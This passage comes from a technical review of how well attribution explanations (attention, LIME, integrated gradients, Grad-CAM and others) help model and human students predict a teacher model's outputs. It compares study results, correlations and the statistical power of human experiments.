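For their other simulator, Hong and Roth withheld explanations at test time, as Pruthi and colleagues had done. The student was Qwen2.5-3B, a language model less than half the size of the teachers. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The student learned to produce the teacher's answer and an explanation, with the loss

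$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

Each term sums the negative log-probabilities of the correct tokens in its part of the output. Training on both terms resembles multitask learning, except that the student writes the explanation instead of labeling the marked tokens. The control student wrote an answer and an explanation in the same format, but with λ = 0, so only the answer counted in training. At test time, both students received the passage and the follow-up question, and Hong and Roth compared their answers with the teacher's.

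The next table gives the gains over the control for two of the teachers, with F1 again giving credit for partly correct answers.

| Explanation in training | Llama-3: exact match | Llama-3: F1 | Mistral: exact match | Mistral: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | −1.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Top sentence and token | −1.0 | −2.2 | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| Top token | −0.8 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Rewritten attribution | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
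| Teacher's explanation after answering | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.3 | +4.1 |
| Teacher's chain of thought | +15.3 | +14.2 | +3.3 | +2.5 |

With Qwen2.5 as the teacher, none of the three templates changed either score by more than 0.3 points. Hong and Roth report that chain of thought was the only kind of explanation that consistently helped, although with Mistral the explanation written after the answer helped slightly more.

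The top sentence raised the judge's score by 16.9 points but lowered the trained student's by one point. For Llama-3, the exact-match results of the four attribution-based explanations differ by only three questions out of 1,204, so their ranking is not meaningful. Hong and Roth attribute the difference between judge and student to what each evaluation measures, since a judge can use an explanation immediately, while a student has to turn it into something it can apply to new questions. A simpler reason is that the student already has the passage at test time, so a quoted sentence gives it no new text.

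The loss may also have put the sentence template at a disadvantage. A quoted sentence has many more tokens than a short answer, so unless λ is small, the student is trained mostly to copy the sentence. If the student writes its answer before the explanation, as the paper's notation suggests, the explanation can't guide the answer at test time and can help only by changing the student's parameters during training.

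### Six values per correlation

Hong and Roth compare the two evaluations using Spearman's ρ, which, like Kendall's τ, measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. They calculate ρ separately for each kind of explanation and report that it is highest for chain of thought and weaker or negative for the template attributions. Recalculating ρ from the printed gains gives −0.31 for the top sentence, −0.12 for the hybrid template and 0.64 for the top token.

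Each of these correlations appears to rest on six values, from three teachers and two metrics. With six independent values, ρ would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and these six are not independent, because exact match and F1 are computed on the same answers. Each correlation also measures only whether an explanation helped the judge and the student most with the same teachers. It doesn't compare how the explanations rank for the judge and for the student. For Llama-3, the τ between the judge's and the student's gains in exact match across the six kinds of explanation is only 0.14.

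In both evaluations, an explanation can score well by helping the student with the task in general, as could happen in the movie-review experiments. Clear reasoning about a passage might teach a student to find answers, or to recognize when there are none. Hong and Roth tested reasoning from other models only with the judge. Training a student of Llama-3 on Mistral's reasoning would show how much of the 15.3 points is specific to Llama-3. Hong and Roth also sampled the follow-up questions at random, whereas Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the teacher's mistakes in the test. Doing so would also help to distinguish students that imitate the teacher from students that just read well.

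### No ranking yet for general-purpose language models

Hong and Roth tested several ways of presenting one attribution method, so their study does not rank attention or gradients. They say they left these out because there are no standard implementations for generative models and because researchers still dispute whether attention is a faithful explanation. The first reason is open to question, since Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), cites recent work that adapts gradient, attention and Shapley methods to language models that generate several tokens. The dispute over attention could equally be a reason to include it, because comparing student gains would add evidence.

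The poor results with trained students also come from a perturbation method, L-SHAP, and may not hold for other kinds of attribution. On movie reviews, LIME, another perturbation method, did little for most trained students, while attention did much better. Attention might therefore have helped the question-answering students.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked several attribution methods for general-purpose generative language models by how much trained students gain from them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' translation experiments come closest, but their students received the attribution maps at test time.

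## Whether people learn from the same explanations

Developers build attribution methods to explain models to people, but the students in these rankings were models. Pruthi and colleagues also tried their protocol with 30 crowdworkers. Each worker studied 40 movie reviews with the BERT teacher's outputs and highlighted words, then predicted the teacher's outputs for 20 new reviews without highlights. The highlights came from attention for one group, LIME for another, and random selection for the third. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews.

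| Highlights in training | Workers' accuracy | p-value against random highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.0 | |
| Attention weights | 69.0 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 68.0 | 0.35 |

The workers with random highlights did best, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The p-value for the difference between attention and LIME is 0.87. The study had no group without highlights, so it can't measure a simulation gain for any method.

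The workers predicted some of the teacher's mistakes. If half of the test outputs were mistakes, a group that got all the other reviews right would still have to predict at least half of the mistakes to reach 75%. Reviews that mislead a classifier may often mislead people in the same way.

### What ten workers per group can show

Even if all workers are equally skilled, luck makes their scores vary. Suppose two groups of n workers each answer m test items with an accuracy near A. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs

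$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,A(1-A)}{m\,d^2}.$$

Attention's highlights beat LIME's by 2.6 points with the BERT-base student on 2,000 reviews. To find a difference of 2.5 points among people, with 20 test reviews each and an accuracy of 70%, the formula gives

$$n=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 0.21}{20\times 0.025^2}\approx 263.$$

With the study's ten workers per group, the true difference would have to be about 13 points to have the same chance of being detected. No attribution method raised any model student's accuracy on these reviews by more than 8.4 points.

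The formula also ignores differences in skill between workers. If the p-values come from ordinary t-tests, the differences between groups have standard errors of roughly 4 to 7 points, whereas chance alone would give 4.6. With the average of these standard errors, detecting a 2.5-point difference would take more than 400 people per group. The crowdworker study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the ranking from model students.

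### LIME helped with tables but not with reviews

An earlier study, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), had a similar problem. It tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One of its two teachers classified sentences from movie reviews, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Of the five kinds of explanation, only LIME also appears in the rankings from model students.

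In the *forward* test, students first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the teacher's outputs, then predicted the teacher's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input with the teacher's output and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. One review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights, and both words remained after the edit, so a student could infer that the output would stay positive.

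With both tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, from a baseline of 70.7% (p = 0.014). On movie reviews, it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval of ±9.6 points. None of the other explanations had a significant effect on either dataset.

The result for income data is weaker than its p-value suggests. Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons, five explanations on two datasets. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower would occur 13% of the time. Practice may also have helped, because everyone made their first predictions without explanations and their second with them. Accuracy on the income data rose by 4.7 points on average across the five explanations, and some of that gain could come from seeing the same examples twice.

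Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the teacher's reasons. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets, including the one where it hardly helped. The ratings did not predict whether students answered correctly. Sun, in contrast, treats a positive correlation between simulatability and people's ratings of usefulness as established, and uses trained model students to estimate how useful explanations are to people. Hase and Bansal's results do not support such a correlation, though their confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a modest one.

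### Integrated gradients helped only while people could see it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people more ways to learn about the teacher. Their 173 crowdworkers, about 25 per group, worked with either a BERT classifier or a simple linear one that distinguished real hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with 90% for BERT, so the workers had few firm beliefs that could interfere with learning how the classifier behaved.

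For each review, a worker first guessed the classifier's output and then had three minutes to change that output by editing the text, without changing the experience the review described. The output updated after every edit. Workers made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts. Highlights appeared while workers edited the 20 training reviews, but not while they edited the 10 test reviews. Arora and colleagues placed a test review after every two training reviews because some of Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

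The table gives the results for BERT. The last two columns show the percentage of reviews on which workers managed to reverse the output.

| Explanation in training | Simulation accuracy | Reversed, training reviews | Reversed, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Word weights from a linear student | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
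| The same, with lists of cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved simulation accuracy across the guesses on all 30 reviews. When workers edited reviews, integrated gradients helped significantly while its highlights were visible, but the benefit almost disappeared on the test reviews. LIME did not help in either phase, even though workers followed its highlights more closely. When they replaced a word in their first edit, they chose one of LIME's top 20% of words 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. Edits to LIME's words lowered the classifier's confidence less.

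The most effective explanation came from a student model. Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's outputs for about 13,700 additional hotel reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. They used the linear model's weights to highlight words and showed workers the 20 strongest words for each class. With these lists, workers reversed the output on 31.6% of the test reviews, significantly more than the control's 12.4%. Without the lists, the linear model's highlights fell just short of significance on the test reviews.

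Attribution methods explain one review at a time, so the reader has to work out what the explanations have in common. The linear student's list of cue words already summarized patterns across thousands of reviews and applied to every new review.

### Pictures with a simple rule and pictures without one

People can learn a lot about a model without any explanation. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had 280 crowdworkers predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about pictures. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 training pictures and 50 test pictures. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

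Showing workers the outcome after each training picture raised their test accuracy by 13.1 points on the first task and from 21.3% to 51.1% on the second. They learned, for example, that the model often answers "no" to the question about rain whatever the picture shows. Adding explanations made no significant difference, whether Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed them only in training, only in the test or in both. These included the model's attention maps and maps from *Grad-CAM*, which uses gradients to mark the image regions that support an answer.

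The Grad-CAM maps did contain useful information. A small neural network that received the question and the map predicted the model's failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% when it received ordinary image features instead of the map. But workers who had seen the outcomes in training already reached about 76% without a map.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) found larger effects of explanations. Their protocol is close to the one for model students. People studied pictures with the teacher's outputs and attribution maps, then predicted the outputs for new pictures without maps. Each person completed three rounds, each with five training pictures and seven test pictures, and could look back at the training pictures during the test. Each group had about 30 people and saw only one kind of map. A control group saw maps of visually striking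 regions, made without the teacher.

The first teacher had to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background instead of the animal. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that differ in subtle features such as their veins. The third classified photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, the teacher had misclassified half of the examples.

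Colin and colleagues divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. The table instead gives the difference in percentage points, averaged over the three rounds, so that it can be compared with the simulation gain.

| Maps in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Striking regions (control) | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
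| Occlusion | +13.3 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 |
| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Gradient | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |

*Occlusion* covers one patch of the picture at a time and records the change in output, and *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves, and no map helped with the foxes.

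The ranking of the methods changed with the task. Integrated gradients beat both simpler gradient methods on huskies and wolves, but the plain gradient was slightly ahead on leaves. Integrated gradients also beat both on average with Pruthi and colleagues' student models. The results differ more from those of Fernandes and colleagues, whose student models for images learned least from integrated gradients, perhaps because they received its scores through softmax.

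Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the fox task because they show which regions influenced the teacher but not which features of those regions mattered. If the maps mark the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the teacher responded to their length, color or shape. They found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, this correlation covers only three tasks, and the fox task differs from the other two in more than this similarity.

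Deletion tests did not predict which maps would help people, and scores on them had a weak and possibly negative relation to usefulness. Some of the methods that helped people least with huskies and leaves scored among the best on deletion tests. When the students were models, usefulness agreed moderately with deletion scores.

### How far the human results can confirm the ranking

The power formula also gives each study's detectable difference, which is the effect that the study would find 80% of the time. In the next table, the figures for Hase and Bansal come from their published confidence intervals for LIME. The other figures account only for sampling error, so the true detectable differences for those studies are larger.

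| Study | People per group | Detectable difference, in points | Methods shared with the model students | Order among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | 10 | 13 | Attention, LIME | Attention ahead by 1.0 point |
| Hase and Bansal | 3 or more | 13 to 14 | LIME | No comparison possible |
| Arora and colleagues | 25 | 7 | Integrated gradients, LIME | Integrated gradients ahead by 0.2 points, and clearly ahead in editing |
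| Colin and colleagues | 30 | 7 to 8 | Gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients first on dogs, second on leaves |

Where the rankings can be compared, the attribution methods fall in mostly the same order for people as for Pruthi and colleagues' model students. But the agreement on simulation accuracy is based on two differences that are both far too small to detect. The better evidence is that integrated gradients beat LIME when people edited reviews, though the model students had a different task.

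None of these studies compared attention with a gradient method. The main result from the student models, that attention ranks first, has therefore been tested directly with people only once. That test compared attention with LIME and random words, with ten workers in each group. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study of attention maps also had a null result, but it did not rank attribution methods.

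More recent human studies mostly address other questions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies the quality of explanations by having participants predict how an AI classifies time series, with heatmaps that overlap the truly decisive stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. This design could show how accurate a heatmap must be before people benefit, which comparisons of existing methods can't show because nobody knows how correct each method is. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares decision rules with feature weights, and *VisionLogic* (2025), which explains image models through visual concepts, has people study explanations and then predict from pictures alone. No study yet appears to have used human participants to rank attention, gradients, integrated gradients and LIME for the same teacher.

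### Why people and models may differ

The student models learned from far more examples than the people in these studies. On movie reviews, the models had between 1,000 and 8,000 examples, while the people had between 15 and 50. If 10% of the words are highlighted in 300-word reviews, a person who studies 40 reviews sees 1,200 highlighted words, and a model that trains on 2,000 reviews sees 60,000. If one method picks useful words only slightly more often than another, the difference can add up over 60,000 words but be too small to detect over 1,200.

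People can sometimes learn from explanations of only a few examples. After five pictures of huskies and wolves, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted the teacher with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 55.7% without maps. That teacher followed a simple rule, which was to classify each picture by its background. A BERT classifier's decisions about movie reviews can't be summarized so briefly, except by saying that it usually gets the sentiment right.

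People also start with beliefs about the task. A worker who finds a review positive may predict "positive" whatever the highlights suggested about the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that such beliefs do the most harm when the teacher is nearly always right, since few examples then correct them. They also note that these beliefs differ between people, which adds noise. Prompted language models also tend to solve the task themselves, which Poché and colleagues compare to *goal neglect*, a psychological term for losing sight of what one was supposed to do. But prior beliefs can't fully explain why highlights didn't help people, because highlights also didn't improve simulation accuracy on fake hotel reviews, where people had little idea of the right answer.

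Highlights also affect a person differently from a model. Attention regularization makes a model respond to every highlighted word, even if it can't determine why the word matters. A person reads the highlights as reasons and can misinterpret them. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried their own tasks, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. A person can also ignore highlights that make no sense, which may be why random words didn't visibly harm the crowdworkers.

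The last difference is whether the explanation is still available when the person needs it. Integrated gradients helped people to edit reviews only while they could see the highlights. They could evidently use the highlights on the review in front of them, but did not learn anything from them that helped with other reviews. A student model cannot use explanations without retaining what it learns, because training stores that in its parameters. However, the workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study gained nothing from the explanation maps, even when the maps stayed on the screen during the test.

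### Building algorithmic students to predict human results

Human studies are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which explanations are worth testing. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a model for this purpose, which they call an *agent*. The agent receives the same information as the participants in a planned study and learns to give the answers they would have to give. For predicting a teacher f, each training example consists of

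$$\big(x_i,\,E(x_i,f)\big)\;\rightarrow\; f(x_i),$$

with E as the explanation. Researchers train one agent for each kind of explanation and then test on people only those with which an agent does well. Unlike Pruthi and colleagues' students, these agents also see explanations at test time.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was to predict the output of the income classifier from Hase and Bansal's study. The second was to decide whether a model's predicted price for a furniture item would rise if the item were longer. The third was to decide whether a classifier's training data contained a particular error, in which an average age had replaced the true ages of some high earners. They recruited 20 crowdworkers per group for each of the last two tasks.

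The table also includes explanations from *SHAP*, which estimates Shapley values, and from a *GAM*, a model that adds up a separate function of each feature. These functions explain the GAM's output. The agents in the first two tasks trained on 16 examples, about as many as the people saw.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the income classifier | LIME | 94.2 | 81.9 |
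| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 89.2 | 75.8 |
| | None | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 |
| | None | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| | GAM | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| | SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| Find the error in the data | SHAP | 100.0 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100.0 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

In all three tasks, the agents identified the explanations that people did best with. They were much worse at predicting how well people would do, since people reached only 67% with explanations that gave the agent a perfect score. Small differences between agents were also unreliable. The order of the last three rows in the second task reverses with 1,000 training examples instead of 16, and Chen and colleagues advise relying only on large differences.

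The match on the first task is weaker evidence than it looks. The LIME explanation included the output that LIME's own linear model predicts for the input, which nearly reveals the answer to an agent that sees it at test time. When the agent received only LIME's word or feature weights, its accuracy with 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% for Anchors. Its accuracy was also lower than with Anchors at 32 and 100 examples. The human figures combine Hase and Bansal's two tests, and in the forward test people could not see explanations while predicting. LIME may therefore have helped the agent and the people for different reasons.

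The furniture task is a fairer comparison because the crowdworkers also had the explanations in front of them. LIME's weight for length is nearly the answer itself, since it estimates whether the price rises or falls with length near that item. The agent needed only four examples to reach 92.9%. The crowdworkers' scores varied widely, and Chen and colleagues believe that many, but not all, of them learned to use the weights.

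Chen and colleagues found in pilot studies that people can easily misread a score. The instructions originally said that a positive importance score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, and followed that rule instead of learning from the feedback. SHAP scores don't support this reading, because a feature can contribute to a high price at its current value even if increasing it would lower the price. The main study used shorter instructions.

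They also trained agents to detect wrong labels in the training data of a dog-breed classifier. Agents given gradient or integrated-gradient maps reached 50 to 65%, while an agent given the classifier's prediction exceeded 95%. This fits an earlier human study in which people relied on the prediction instead of the map. The dog-breed experiment is their only comparison that includes gradient methods, and none of their comparisons includes attention.

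Chen and colleagues distinguish their agents from Pruthi and colleagues' students, which were not designed to imitate a human study. To support this distinction, they cite a significant difference between the results of the crowdworkers and the model students. However, the crowdworker study had ten workers per group, too few to establish such a difference. An agent with about 40 training reviews and no explanations at test time would match those workers more closely, but it would also need to know, as they do, what a good or bad review sounds like.
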